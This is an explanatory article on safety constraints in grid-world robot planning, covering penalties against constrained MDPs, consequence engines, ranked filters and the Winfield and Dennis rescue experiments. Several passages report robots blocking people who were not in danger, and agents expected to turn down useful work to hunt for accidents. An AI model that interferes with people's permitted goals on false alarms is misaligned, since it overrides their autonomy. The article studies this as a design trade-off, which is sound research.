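# Conflicts between safety constraints and goal pursuit in grid-world planning with moving humans

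## The planning problem: a robot, a person and a hazard on a grid

A grid world is a board of square cells on which software agents move one step at a time. Artificial intelligence researchers use grid worlds as simplified planning problems. In the problems described here, a robot and a person each have a destination to reach on a board that contains a hazard, such as a pit or a pool of lava. The robot also has an instruction to keep the person from harm. This instruction often conflicts with reaching its own destination, and most of the research concerns what the robot does when that happens.

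Real robots do not move from square to square, but a grid makes the learning problem very simple and limits the confounding factors in an experiment. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a collection of small test problems from the AI company DeepMind, gives these two reasons for using one. It also suggests that an algorithm that behaves unsafely on a grid of at most ten cells by ten is unlikely to behave safely in the real world, where testing is much harder. Success on a grid, however, proves little about whether a robot would be safe in a warehouse.

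### The board and the moves

Each cell is empty or contains something such as a wall, a hazard or an agent's destination. An agent occupies one cell and on its turn steps left, right, up or down. With two agents, the designer must also decide who moves first. In *Implementing Asimov’s First Law of Robotics*, Alvarez, Berge and colleagues (2017) used a 15×15 board with lava, where the person moves first and then the robot, each by one cell per turn. They ruled out diagonal steps so that one agent could block the other's path. Equal speed also matters, because a robot that starts directly behind a walking person never gets in front.

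The usual measure of distance on such a board is Manhattan distance, the number of columns between two cells plus the number of rows. For cells (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) it is |x₁ − x₂| + |y₁ − y₂|. On an open board this equals the number of moves needed, and obstacles can only lengthen the route. A* ("A star"), the standard search method for shortest routes, keeps extending whichever partial route has the smallest sum of steps taken and estimated steps remaining. With Manhattan distance as the estimate, A* returns a shortest route if any route exists.

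In the simulation by Alvarez and colleagues, the robot and the person both plan with A*. The problem arises because the robot's search excludes the lava cells, while the person's shortest route may run straight through them.

Route-finding treats the rest of the grid as fixed. The usual model for decisions in a changing world is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the present state and the action) and a reward function, which assigns a number to each step. The planner looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier states or actions.

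With one robot and one person, the simplest state is a pair of cells, one for each. A 5×5 board then has 25 × 25 = 625 states, few enough for a computer to go through them all. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) moved an earlier laboratory experiment onto a 5×5 board so they could check every possible run of the program, which requires a finite number of states.

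The person's next step also depends on where they are going, so the two positions are not enough to predict it. Dennis and colleagues made the movement random, giving each of two simulated people a 50% probability of moving towards a hole on each turn. Alvarez and colleagues gave the person a fixed destination, which is part of the world's full state but hidden from the robot, so the robot has to guess it from the person's movement.

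### A price on harm or a limit on it

The easiest way to represent harm in an MDP is to subtract a penalty from the reward. Leike and colleagues use default rewards of +50 for reaching the goal and −1 for every step. Suppose a designer adds −100 for colliding with a person. A short route past the person carries a 5% chance of collision, and a safe detour takes six more steps. The robot takes the short route because its expected penalty is 5 points, while the detour's extra steps would lose 6. If the designer doubles the penalty, the robot takes the detour, but it would still take the short route if the chance of collision were 2%. With a 200-point penalty, the robot accepts up to a 3% risk of hitting someone to save six steps.

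Published experiments contain the same mismatch. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019), an agent on a 5×5 board earned +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for stepping into lava and 0 for running out of time. The evaluation counted running out of time as acceptable and lava as unacceptable. Yet a gamble with a 60% chance of the goal and a 40% chance of lava has an expected reward of 0.2, which is higher than the 0 for standing still until time runs out.

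A constrained MDP keeps the two quantities apart. Alongside the reward it has a cost function that counts harm, and the planner solves

maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ d.

A policy that exceeds the limit d is ruled out, whatever its reward. If d is above zero, the rule allows some harm on average. If d is exactly zero and costs are never negative, harm must have probability zero, which is what most people would mean by "the robot must not hurt anyone". The island problem of Leike and colleagues follows the same idea. A robot that is not waterproof crosses an island, and a signal separate from the reward gives its Manhattan distance to the nearest water. That distance must stay above zero, even while the robot is learning. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) includes the problem as a test.

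On a small board with a limit of zero, a penalty can do the same job as the constraint if some harmless policy exists. It must be large enough that every harmful policy scores worse than a harmless one. How large depends on the reward at stake and on the smallest chance of harm that a harmful policy can carry, so the right penalty differs from board to board. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, warns that the large coefficients penalty methods often need can lead to overly conservative behaviour.

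When the limit is above zero, the equivalence fails even in theory. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a two-state example in which the best permitted policy has to randomise between staying and moving. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that does not randomise. So if the designer folds the constraint into the reward, even at the ideal exchange rate, the right policy only ties with others, some of which break the limit. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) shows that a class of problems that includes constrained MDPs cannot in general be expressed as a single fixed reward on states and actions.

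The practical objection is perhaps the stronger one. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) make it in *Position* about training neural networks, but it also applies here. A penalty coefficient sets a trade-off without stating the required level of safety. Lowering the coefficient relaxes the requirement but looks like routine tuning, whereas anyone can see a change to a stated limit. Ramirez et al. do not object to penalties for soft preferences, and preferring a short route is a reasonable example of one.

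Sometimes no policy satisfies the constraints, which leaves the constrained problem without a solution, whereas a planner that uses penalties always returns a policy.

### Not causing harm and preventing it

The usual starting point for deciding what the robot is responsible for is the First Law of Robotics, from a 1942 story by the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov. Its first half, "A robot may not injure a human being", is an avoidance constraint, which forbids the robot from causing harm itself. The second half, "or, through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm", is a protective constraint, which requires the robot to act against dangers it did not create. Alvarez and colleagues translated both halves to the grid. The robot injures a person if it moves into a cell the person occupies. It allows harm through inaction if a person moves into a dangerous cell and the robot made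 no attempt to stop them.

Under those definitions, a robot can always satisfy the avoidance constraint by standing still. Standing still does not guarantee that it satisfies the protective constraint, which concerns the person's next step. The robot does not choose that step and can only limit the person's options by occupying a cell on their path. It must act before the harm occurs, based on a prediction. A robot under a protective constraint is therefore designed to interfere with people, including some who will turn out to have been in no danger.

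Asimov described this problem in a 1947 story. Robots keep dragging researchers away from radiation that the researchers can safely tolerate for a while, so the engineers remove from some of the machines the second half of the First Law, which forbids allowing harm through inaction. The change creates a loophole, because a modified robot could drop a weight above someone, knowing that it can catch the weight in time, and then not catch it.

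*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) was the first serious attempt to build the law into a planner, but it covered only the law's first half. It deals mainly with software agents. In one example, an agent ordered to free up disk space deletes irreplaceable files. The paper introduces a type of constraint, *dont-disturb*, which specifies a condition that none of the agent's actions may make false. Before adding an action to a plan, the planner checks each of its effects against every such constraint. If it finds a conflict, it looks for a way to avoid the violation, for instance by copying a file to tape before deleting it. If it can't find one, it rejects the action and looks for another plan, and if there is none, the agent should refuse the order. Under a weaker constraint, *restore*, the agent should clean up after itself, but the user's goal takes priority. The ranking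 is strict, so no amount of task success justifies a *dont-disturb* violation.

Such constraints never contradict one another, because they forbid only new damage by the agent, so the agent can satisfy them all by doing nothing. But the planner assumes that it has complete information and that nothing changes except through the agent. A person walking across the grid violates the second assumption. Leike and colleagues later added that specifying every safety constraint by hand is laborious and brittle.

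Weld and Etzioni considered the second half of the law, which they called "vigilance", and set it aside. An agent that does not know what people are trying to do may work against them. They expected users to find vigilance extremely annoying, and they feared that an agent might turn down useful work to spend all its time looking for accidents to prevent.

Twenty years later, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) took up this unfinished work in *Towards an ethical robot*, using small wheeled robots. One carried a consequence engine, a component that simulates each available action and filters the actions by their predicted outcomes. A second robot played the part of a person heading for a hole. As Winfield (2014) described it in a blog post with the same title, the first robot left its path, headed the other one off and then resumed its journey. With a single stand-in to protect, it succeeded in every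 run, helped by the stand-in's collision-avoidance reflex, which made it turn away when the rescuer came near. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only one other effort that had given physical robots any moral principles. The grid versions by Dennis and colleagues and Alvarez and colleagues grew out of this laboratory work.

### One board, three conflicts

In this example, a robot and a person move on a grid of five columns and five rows, where (4, 1) means column 4, row 1, counted from the bottom left corner. There is a pit at (5, 3). The person starts at (1, 3) and walks right along row 3, unaware of the pit. Three moves take the person to (4, 3), and a fourth leads into the pit. The robot starts at (4, 1), and its destination is (1, 1), three moves to its left. The person moves first on each turn, neither agent may enter the other's cell, and the robot may not enter the pit. If the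 person's way is blocked, the person stops and sees the pit.

If the robot follows its shortest route, it reaches its destination on turn three and the person falls into the hazard on turn four. The only cell on the person's path that the robot can reach in time is (4, 3). If it moves up twice, it gets there on turn two, when the person is at (3, 3), and the person stops. The robot is then five moves from its destination, so its trip takes seven moves instead of three.

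Now suppose that the person was only going to (4, 3), to stand beside the pit, and knew it was there. The person's first three moves are the same as before. Only the fourth would show where the person was going, but the robot's last chance to reach (4, 3) comes on turn two. A robot that must rule out a fall therefore acts as it did before and stops on the cell that the person wanted to reach. It blocks the person's goal even though nobody was in danger. Alvarez and colleagues got this result when they sent their simulated person past the lava to a safe destination and the robot still tried to stop the person. They observed that the robot had broken none of Asimov's laws, which do not list lost autonomy as a harm.

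In the final case, the person again heads for the pit, unaware of it, but the robot starts one cell further right, at (5, 1). It now needs three moves to reach (4, 3), and the person gets there first, so no sequence of permitted moves prevents the fall. A planner with a hard protective constraint finds no acceptable policy. For a planner with a penalty, the penalty is the same whatever the robot does, so it does not affect the choice of policy, and the robot sets off for (1, 1) as if nobody were there. Neither result is much use to a designer, who has to decide separately what the robot should do when it cannot prevent the fall.

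Dennis and colleagues met this case on a board with a hole in the centre. Their robot could cross to any cell in one straight-line move, but in some positions the hole lay between it and the person. They proved that the robot always reached its own target, but could not prove that nobody ever fell in. They could rule out a fall only for a person whom the robot had registered as in danger and to whom it had a safe path.

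The way the First Law is formalised determines whether a robot that arrives too late has broken it. Alvarez and colleagues defined inaction as making no attempt, so under their definition a robot that sets off and fails has complied. The same robot has broken the law if the constraint is based on the number of people in the pit.

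## How a harm constraint overrides the robot's own goal

A designer can put a harm constraint in a separate component and leave the robot's normal controller in place. Winfield, Blum and Liu built their wheeled robot this way. The normal controller could drive to the destination unaided, and a consequence engine ran alongside it and changed the choice of action when a prediction gave reason to. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) builds on this design by putting a consequence engine into a robot arm's control system and adding a learned estimate of risk.

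### Simulating and scoring every action

The engine starts from the current positions of the robot, the person and the hole. It simulates each possible robot action together with the person's expected movement and records what happens to the robot and the person. An evaluator gives each outcome a danger score: 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. The engine compares the actions only after it has simulated all of them.

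Winfield, Blum and Liu illustrate this with four actions. The hole is straight ahead of the robot, and a person is walking towards the hole from the robot's right.

| Robot's action | Robot's score | Person's score | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot and person collide |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls |

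A robot that chose actions using only its own score would turn left or stand still. The engine instead checks first whether the person is equally safe whatever the robot does. If so, it returns the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise, it returns the action or actions with the least unsafe outcome for the person. Here the person's scores are 10, 10, 4 and 10, so the second case applies and the robot turns right, into the person's path. Standing still would have avoided the collision, but the engine doesn't use the robot's own score in that case.

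The robot chooses the gentle collision because the rule measures all harm to the person on one scale, whoever causes it. Bumping into someone breaks the avoidance constraint, and letting them fall breaks the protective one. Weld and Etzioni's *dont-disturb* constraints never allowed an agent to cause harm in order to prevent other harm. Winfield, Blum and Liu accept that their robot will sometimes break the first half of Asimov's law to obey the rest.

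This depends on the designer's judgement that a collision is mild. The size of the difference doesn't affect the rule, so the robot would also choose a collision scored at 9. But if the robot were a heavy vehicle and a collision also scored 10, the person would have a 10 in every row. The rule would then treat all four actions as equally safe for the person, and the robot would protect itself while the person fell. In the laboratory, a score of 4 overstated the danger. Winfield (2025) explains in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* that it stood for ordinary obstacle avoidance, with no collision.

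Actions therefore also count as "equally safe" when the person is certain to fall whichever one the robot takes. In the earlier example on the 5×5 board, a robot starting at (5, 1) could not reach the person in time. Every action scores 10 for that person, so the first branch applies and the robot heads for its own destination, as it would with a penalty.

Taken literally, the rule can also allow the robot to drive into the hole. Suppose the person is walking safely past the hole and would be harmed only if the robot turned right and bumped into them. The person's scores for the robot's four actions are 0, 0, 4 and 0. Because the scores differ, the rule's second branch applies and returns every action that scores 0 for the person, including driving straight into the hole. The physical robot never did this, because its scoring penalised actions that took it into the hole.

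### A filter with a fixed order

Dennis and colleagues wrote a formal version that closes this gap by considering the people first and then the robot. The designer supplies a list of parties in order of priority and a table of how severe each outcome is. For a party h and an action a, let s_h(a) be the sum of the severity scores that the simulation predicts for h. From any set of actions A, the filter keeps those with the lowest sum:

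K(h, A) = {a in A : s_h(a) ≤ s_h(b) for every b in A}.

The filter runs once for each party on the list, and each run starts with the actions that survived the last:

A₁ = K(people, A), then A₂ = K(robot, A₁).

From A₂ the robot takes whichever action brings it closest to its destination.

When the person is walking towards the hole, A₁ contains only "ahead right", so neither the robot's safety nor its goal can affect the choice. When the person is walking safely past, A₁ contains "ahead left", "straight ahead" and "stand still". The second run removes "straight ahead", because the robot would fall, and the robot chooses between the remaining two according to its goal. A₁ never includes an action that is worse for people than some alternative, however much that action would help the robot.

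The strict order applies between people and the robot, but not among people. Dennis and colleagues treat all the people as one party and add up their scores to minimise the number of people harmed, so the sizes of the scores matter within that party. With the laboratory scores, one fall counts 10 and three collisions count 12, so the filter would let one person fall into the hole rather than bump gently into three.

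Dennis and colleagues also point out that a fixed order allows no exceptions. A designer might want the robot to pass a little too close to someone if that saves it from destruction. The filter cannot make this exception, because it treats even the mildest harm to a person as worse than the worst harm to the robot. It also gives each outcome the same severity in every context.

### The weighted sum on the real robots

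The physical robots used a sum. Their simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, and the engine began a new cycle every half second, so it could simulate about 300 seconds of movement per cycle. Each simulation covered 10 seconds, so the engine could test about 30 actions. Winfield, Blum and Liu used a 6×5 grid of points, covering a square metre around the hole and the goal, and treated driving to each point as one action.

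They scored the points using potential functions, which assign a number to every position. One function favoured points near the robot's goal. A second, stronger function favoured points near another robot, but only when the simulation showed that robot in danger. Dennis and colleagues describe the final score as a weighted sum of four things: closeness to the goal, danger to the robot, danger to the people, and closeness to the people. The robot took the action with the highest total.

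A sum lets enough benefit in one column make up for harm in another. In the four-action table the two methods happen to agree, because the collision has the lowest combined score (8, against 10, 20 and 10) as well as the lowest score for the person. They can disagree once the goal counts. Suppose a planner on a 5×5 board adds up costs and picks the lowest total:

cost = w × person's score + robot's score + steps left to the goal,

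where w is the weight on harm to the person. The person is about to fall, and the robot can either carry on to its goal or block the way. In the first situation, blocking means a gentle collision and leaves the robot six steps from its goal. In the second, the robot can block the way only by ending up in the hole itself, which counts as 8 steps, the longest distance on an open board of this size.

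| Situation and action | Person | Robot | Steps | Cost, w = 1 | Cost, w = 2 | Cost, w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either situation: carry on | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| First situation: block | 4 | 4 | 6 | 14 | 18 | 30 |
| Second situation: block | 4 | 10 | 8 | 22 | 26 | 38 |

With the ranked filter, the robot blocks in both situations, because 4 is less than 10 in the person's column. With the sum and a weight of 1, the robot lets the person fall in both. With a weight of 2, it protects the person when the rescue requires little sacrifice but lets them fall when the rescue would destroy the robot. A designer who tested only the first situation would conclude that a weight of 2 was enough.

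With a weight of 5, the two methods always agree on this board if there is only one person. The smallest possible difference in the person's score is 4, and the rest of the sum can differ by at most 10 + 8 = 18, so with any weight above 18/4 = 4.5, a difference in the person's score outweighs everything else. Dennis and colleagues note that suitable weights reproduce the ranked behaviour, and that the laboratory robots had such weights. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) states more generally that a finite weighted sum usually permits trade-offs between priority levels, except in special settings such as a discrete set of options with linear objectives.

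A small grid with three possible scores is such a setting, but the required weight depends on the number of people. With two people on the same grid, the robot may have to choose between two collisions (8 points) and one fall (10 points). The smallest difference between possible scores is then 2, so the weight has to exceed 9.

Probabilities cause more trouble, because differences in risk can be arbitrarily small. Raising the weight, like raising the collision penalty earlier, lowers the risk the planner accepts, but never to zero. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, state the strict alternative as an axiom called "Safety First", under which any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe option. They show that no single reward number can represent such preferences. The planner needs separate numbers for safety and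 reward, and compares rewards only when safety is tied. They also show that the best policies under this ranking keep many convenient properties of ordinary MDP policies that are lost in constrained MDPs.

Strict ranking has the opposite weakness. Suppose one action takes the robot to its goal and leaves the person 3.00 metres from the hole, while another leaves the person 3.01 metres away but makes no progress toward the goal. Strict ranking chooses the second action because it leaves the person farther from the hole. When the scores are fine-grained, exact ties are rare, so the goal almost never affects the choice, and a tiny error in the simulation can decide what the robot does.

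Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, deal with this by setting a threshold for each criterion. If two plans both keep the person far enough from danger, the robot treats them as equal and moves on to the next criterion. With the 1.5-metre threshold from most of their trials, both actions in the example pass. But the ranking no longer distinguishes between 1.6 metres and 3 metres, so the designer has again decided how much danger is acceptable. Unlike the 2015 filter, their ranking follows the order of Asimov's laws, so a destination that a person has ordered the robot to reach outranks the robot's own safety.

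Bremner and colleagues dropped the weighted sum because people find it hard to see why one plan was chosen over another, and because arbitrary numbers make exhaustive checking much harder. A weighted sum is quick to compute and easy to tune, but for a small set of actions with a few possible scores, the ranked filter seems the better choice because its priorities are visible and stay the same when the grid changes.

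### One person to protect, then two

Winfield, Blum and Liu ran three sets of trials in a 220 by 180 centimetre arena with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. In the first set, the robot was alone and its direct route to the goal ran through the hole, but it drove round the hole every time.

In the second set of runs, the rescuer had to save a single stand-in, and it succeeded every time. The stand-in could not detect the hole and drove straight at it. In a typical run, the engine predicted the fall 4.0 seconds after the start, and the rescuer intercepted the stand-in at 5.6 seconds and reached its own goal at 14.8 seconds. The rescue delayed the rescuer, but it could still reach its goal because the second potential function dropped to zero once the danger had passed.

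The trials took place under favourable conditions. A camera system tracked both robots, the experimenters had programmed the hole into the simulation, and a laptop did the computing. The engine made the crude prediction that the stand-in would continue in a straight line at its current speed. Real stand-ins drifted, but the engine started again from their measured positions every half second, so the error shrank as the robots came together. The trials show that the override works when the robot knows where everything is, but they do not show whether it works when the robot has to find the hole and the person with its own sensors.

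In the third set, two stand-ins headed for the hole from equal distances. According to Winfield's blog post, the robot saved one of them in 16 of the 33 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14. It therefore saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

The experimenters had meant the two dangers to be perfectly balanced, and they were surprised that the robot did so well. They attributed its successes to noise. The robots never started from exactly the same positions or at exactly the same moment, so the engine sometimes predicted one stand-in's fall before the other's, and the rescuer set off towards that one. In the three double rescues, it finished the first rescue early enough to reach the second stand-in as well.

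The 14 failures are more instructive, because the robot had time to save at least one stand-in. Winfield saw in the videos that the robot started towards one stand-in, turned round when the engine registered the danger to the other, and lost so much time that it reached neither. In one run, the engine had detected both dangers by 5.7 seconds, and the robot missed its last chance at 10.5 seconds. It then turned back towards its goal, as the if-then rule requires when no action can help, and arrived at 21.2 seconds.

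A robot can lose the chance to save anyone by changing direction once. In a one-row example, it stands midway between two cells where it could block a person, each three moves away, and both people will fall in four turns. If it goes directly to either cell, it arrives with a turn to spare. If it takes one step right and then one step left, it is back where it started with only two turns left, too few to reach either cell.

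These reversals can happen because the engine rescores its options every half second and keeps no record of its last choice. *Ethics for Autonomous Robots* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2015) calls the robot "in effect, memoryless". The engine gives no extra weight to a rescue already under way or to the distance covered, so when the two options are nearly equal, a small change in the measurements can reverse their order. *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) reports the same behaviour in three of five trials with humanoid NAO robots and calls the robot "pathologically indecisive".

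A ranked filter does not remove the tie. Whichever person the robot saves, the other falls, so both rescues have the same total safety score for people. If they are also equally safe for the robot, it uses its goal to break the tie and saves whichever person is more conveniently placed for its own journey. Few designers would want that rule. Winfield, Blum and Liu left out any rule for choosing between the two stand-ins because they thought it should come from ethics, not engineering.

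### What it costs to commit

The obvious remedy is for the robot to remember its first decision and stick to it. Over the 33 runs, the robot saved 22 of the 66 stand-ins, and in 14 runs it saved none. If sticking to its first decision could have saved one stand-in in each of those 14 runs and changed nothing else, the total would have been 36.

Winfield and colleagues nevertheless dismiss this remedy as "just as bad", because it replaces indecision with "uni-decision". A robot that never reconsiders will keep chasing someone who has already stopped or turned away. It will also keep pursuing the first person when it can no longer reach them but could still reach the second. And if it stays committed after the first rescue, it misses the chance to rescue the second person too.

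Earlier research on software agents found the same trade-off. *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (2011) cites 1991 experiments by Kinny and Georgeff that compared "bold" agents, which never reconsidered their intentions, with "cautious" agents, which reconsidered them before every step. The bold agents performed better in fairly static worlds and the cautious ones in rapidly changing worlds. A board with moving people is closer to a rapidly changing world, which is a reason against committing unconditionally to a plan.

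"Just as bad" still seems too strong for these trials, where the stand-ins drove steadily towards the hole and changing target was the main cause of failure. The robot could also commit only to its choice of person, continue to update its route, and drop the choice as soon as that person was safe or out of reach. That would keep the frequent corrections that made the single rescues reliable. The robot would still sometimes pass up a better rescue that appeared halfway through, and the designer would have to decide how much better the new option must be to justify a switch.

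### The 5×5 model and the person it failed to protect

On the 5×5 board of Dennis and colleagues, the robot and the two people started in a column along one side, and the hole was in the centre. For each cell the robot might move to, the program worked out which cells a straight path there would cross. It predicted that the robot would fall if the path crossed the hole, and that it would collide with a person if the path crossed that person's cell. It predicted that a person would fall once they stood next to the hole.

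Their model checker, which tests whether a property holds in every possible run, could not rule out a fall. To calculate the probability of one, the researchers exported the model to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. Human 1 never fell, and human 2 fell with probability 0.71875, or 23/32. One would expect a fraction like this from a model whose only randomness is a series of 50% chances.

The robot's first move caused this. Neither person was next to the hole at the start, so the program registered no danger to either of them. Every move that avoided the hole and the people was equally good for everyone, so the robot chose among those moves based on its goal. The hole kept it from reaching the goal in one move, so it went to the far corner, the closest point to the goal that it could safely reach. This put the hole between the robot and human 2, so when human 2 walked up to the hole,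 the robot had no safe straight path to them.

Although the robot's goal had the lowest priority, it still determined who was protected. The filter worked as designed, since no move available on the first turn was predicted to harm anyone. It compares single actions by their immediate outcomes, a limit that *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) finds in consequence engines generally. It therefore did not rule out a position from which a later rescue would be impossible. Dennis and colleagues note that the result would have been different if the robot had chosen at random among safe cells equally far from the hole.

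Their proof about people whom the robot knew to be in danger and could safely reach held for both people because of the same accident of layout. Whenever both were in danger together, the hole blocked the way to human 2, so the robot never had to choose between two people it could reach. In a layout where it could reach both, one would not expect the proof to hold, because the robot can't go to two places at once.

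The model's results also differ from those in the laboratory. In the model, at least one person stayed out of the hole in every run, and both did in about 28% of runs. With the physical robots, those figures were 58% and 9%. Dennis and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the crudeness of the board, on which the robot can reach any cell in a single time step. The robot therefore cannot change direction partway, so the model could not reproduce the dithering that caused the laboratory failures. The simulated people also moved at random, whereas their stand-ins in the laboratory drove steadily towards the hole.

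### Proofs about the ranking

Dennis and colleagues then tested the filter alone, without a board, on four abstract actions. Each action could have any combination of four outcomes: a person in the hole, the robot in the hole, a person in a collision, and the robot in a collision. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 65,536 for all four, and the model checker went through every one.

They proved that the filter selects an action that it predicts will put a person in the hole only if every other action has the same predicted result. They also proved that it selects an action that puts the robot in the hole only if every alternative would do the same, put a person in the hole, or involve a person in a collision. Within this model, the filter therefore never harms a person to save the robot.

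Bremner and colleagues later verified the ranking in a decision module that they had also run on physical robots. With two candidate plans, the model had 1,192 states and each property took less than a minute to check. With three plans, it had 1,708,076 states and each property took between 64 and 76 hours, even after they assumed that the comparisons between plans were consistent with one another. The robot compared five plans in some of its trials.

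All these proofs concern predicted outcomes. If the simulation wrongly predicts that a person will stop before the hole, the filter can rank every action correctly and the person will still fall. The filter also cannot prevent harm when every available action is harmful, because it then correctly returns the least harmful one. Human 2 fell even though the filter's ranking had passed every test. Bremner and colleagues accept this limit, arguing that in an unpredictable world verification cannot show that a robot always does the right thing, only that it acts for the right reasons given the information it has.

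Even when a program correctly ranks a constraint above its goal, the constraint can block the more important outcome. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a smart home that failed to evacuate people from a fire at night. Its program followed the principle of double effect, which among other things forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. The developers had given the lights a value of −1 because they use electricity, and people's safety a value of +10. The people needed light to find their way out, but the program counted the lights as a bad means to a good end and did not switch them on. Adding the two values would have favoured evacuation, with a total of +9.

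The program had applied its principle correctly, but the developers had not foreseen the result. Dennis and Fisher doubt that the people affected would have noticed the problem either if asked to approve the rules. They recommend a second kind of check that tests the whole system in specific scenarios where the right answer is clear, for example that the house always evacuates people in a fire, day or night. The equivalent check on the 5×5 board is that nobody ever falls into the hole, and the robot failed it.

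## How danger is detected, and why the robot blocks people who were safe

On the 5×5 board, Dennis and colleagues' robot detected danger only when a person stood next to the hole, which was too late to help human 2. Alvarez and colleagues gave their robot a longer warning distance, of up to six cells, but it then also tried to stop a person who was in no danger.

### What the robot knows about the person

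Their robot plans a route to its own destination, but a separate "ethical layer" checks each step before the robot takes it. They took this design from Vanderelst and Winfield's laboratory work. The layer uses simple models of the board, the robot's controller and the person to calculate a number for the danger the person will be in if they carry on as they are. Depending on that number, the layer either lets the robot continue or makes a new plan.

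The only inputs to the model of the person are the person's direction of travel, which Alvarez and colleagues call "facing", and the Manhattan distance from the person to the nearest lava.

Vanderelst and Winfield's robot had an easier problem. Its arena had only two places that could be dangerous, so the direction a stand-in faced showed which one the stand-in was heading for. The robot was also faster than the stand-in. On the 15×15 board, any cell can contain lava, and the robot is no faster than the person. The robot can never be certain that the person is heading for danger, which Alvarez and colleagues consider more realistic.

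With one person on the board, they counted six cells from lava as low danger and four cells or fewer as high danger. The robot had nobody else to protect, so it set out to intercept the person as soon as the danger reached the low level. In the illustrated run, the robot headed for its own goal until the person had made four moves, then left its route, blocked the person and later went on to its goal. They ran the simulation many times with different starting positions and lava but give no success rate, so the results show that the rescue can work, but not how often.

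A threshold of six cells covers much of a board this size. If the edge of the board doesn't cut any off, there are 2d(d + 1) cells within Manhattan distance d of a single lava cell. That gives 40 cells for a threshold of four and 84 for a threshold of six. With one lava cell in the middle of a 15×15 board, a person would count as in at least low danger on more than a third of the other cells.

### Two people and a tie

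The second scenario used a smaller board with two people, modelled on the one by Dennis and colleagues, but each person had a fixed destination instead of moving at random. Alvarez and colleagues reduced the thresholds to one cell for high danger and two for low danger. Even so, they report that the robot always classified both people as in danger until they were safe, dead or at their destinations.

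The robot goes first to a person in high danger. If both people are at the same danger level, it chooses the one it checked last in its list. In the illustrated run, it failed to save the person labelled Human2.

This tie-break depends on the order in which the program stores the two people, which is no reason to save one rather than the other. But as long as that order stays the same, the robot chooses the same person in a tie on every turn, so a tie cannot make it turn back and forth as the laboratory robots did.

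The danger levels can also lead the robot to prioritize someone it cannot save. To block a person who is one cell from lava and about to step into it, the robot would have to stand in the lava, but its route search excludes lava cells. If the robot can save people only by blocking their next cell, it will prioritize this person over someone two cells away whom it might still reach. Alvarez and colleagues suggest as future work that the robot could sacrifice itself by standing in the lava for a limited time. They also note that the robot would need to consider which people it can still rescue.

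### Why facing direction misses some people

The robot uses a person's facing direction by checking for lava ahead of them in their row or column. This works when the person walks straight toward lava, but Alvarez and colleagues point out that a person can zig-zag into lava without ever facing it.

Suppose the person starts at (1, 1), with columns and rows again counted from the bottom left, and the lava is at (4, 4). The person moves right, up, right, up, right, up. After the first move they are at (2, 1), facing along row 1, which has no lava. After the second they are at (2, 2), facing up column 2, which also has none. After each of the next three moves, the row or column they are facing along still has no lava, and the sixth move takes them into it.

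This case is common. There are 20 shortest routes from (1, 1) to (4, 4), and 12 of them end with a turn, so the person never faces the lava before stepping into it. On another six, the person first faces the lava from one cell away. Only the two routes with a single turn give the robot an earlier sign, when the person is two cells away. A* scores all 20 routes equally, so it does not steer a simulated person towards the ones that the robot can recognise.

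Alvarez and colleagues added the distance threshold because of such paths. The zig-zagging person gets one cell closer to the lava with every move, so a threshold of six would trigger the alarm at the start, and a threshold of two at (3, 3), two moves before the fall.

The paper gives two different accounts of how the robot combines the two tests. In the introduction, a person counts as in danger if they are both facing lava and within the threshold. Under that rule, the threshold can only remove alarms, and the robot still misses the person who zig-zags. According to the discussion, the threshold lets the robot react to zig-zag paths, which is possible only if being near lava is enough by itself to count as danger. The reported false alarms suggest that being near lava was enough.

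### The person who was never going to touch the lava

In a variant of the first scenario, the robot tried to stop a person who was safe. Alvarez and colleagues had reduced the lava to two cells and moved the person's destination two cells north, so the route passed close to the lava without touching it. The robot also tried to stop a person whose route went around the lava.

These interventions are false alarms, because the people would have stayed safe without them. Alvarez and colleagues describe the choice of threshold as a trade-off. A short warning distance makes the robot more likely to recognise danger too late to save the person, while a long one makes it more likely to interfere unnecessarily.

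### An early trigger and a late one

A small example shows how the trade-off depends on the layout. On a 7×7 board with lava at (6, 4), a person starts at (1, 4) and walks right along row 4. The person's destination is equally likely to be in the lava, at the top of the board or at the bottom. Walls keep the three routes together as far as (4, 4), two cells before the lava, where the person either turns up or down towards a safe destination or walks straight on into the lava.

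| Danger threshold | Person's position at the alarm | Destinations that set it off | Share of false alarms | Free cells between person and lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cells | (2, 4) | All three | 2/3 | 3 |
| 3 cells | (3, 4) | All three | 2/3 | 2 |
| 2 cells | (4, 4) | All three | 2/3 | 1 |
| 1 cell | (5, 4) | Lava only | 0 | 0 |

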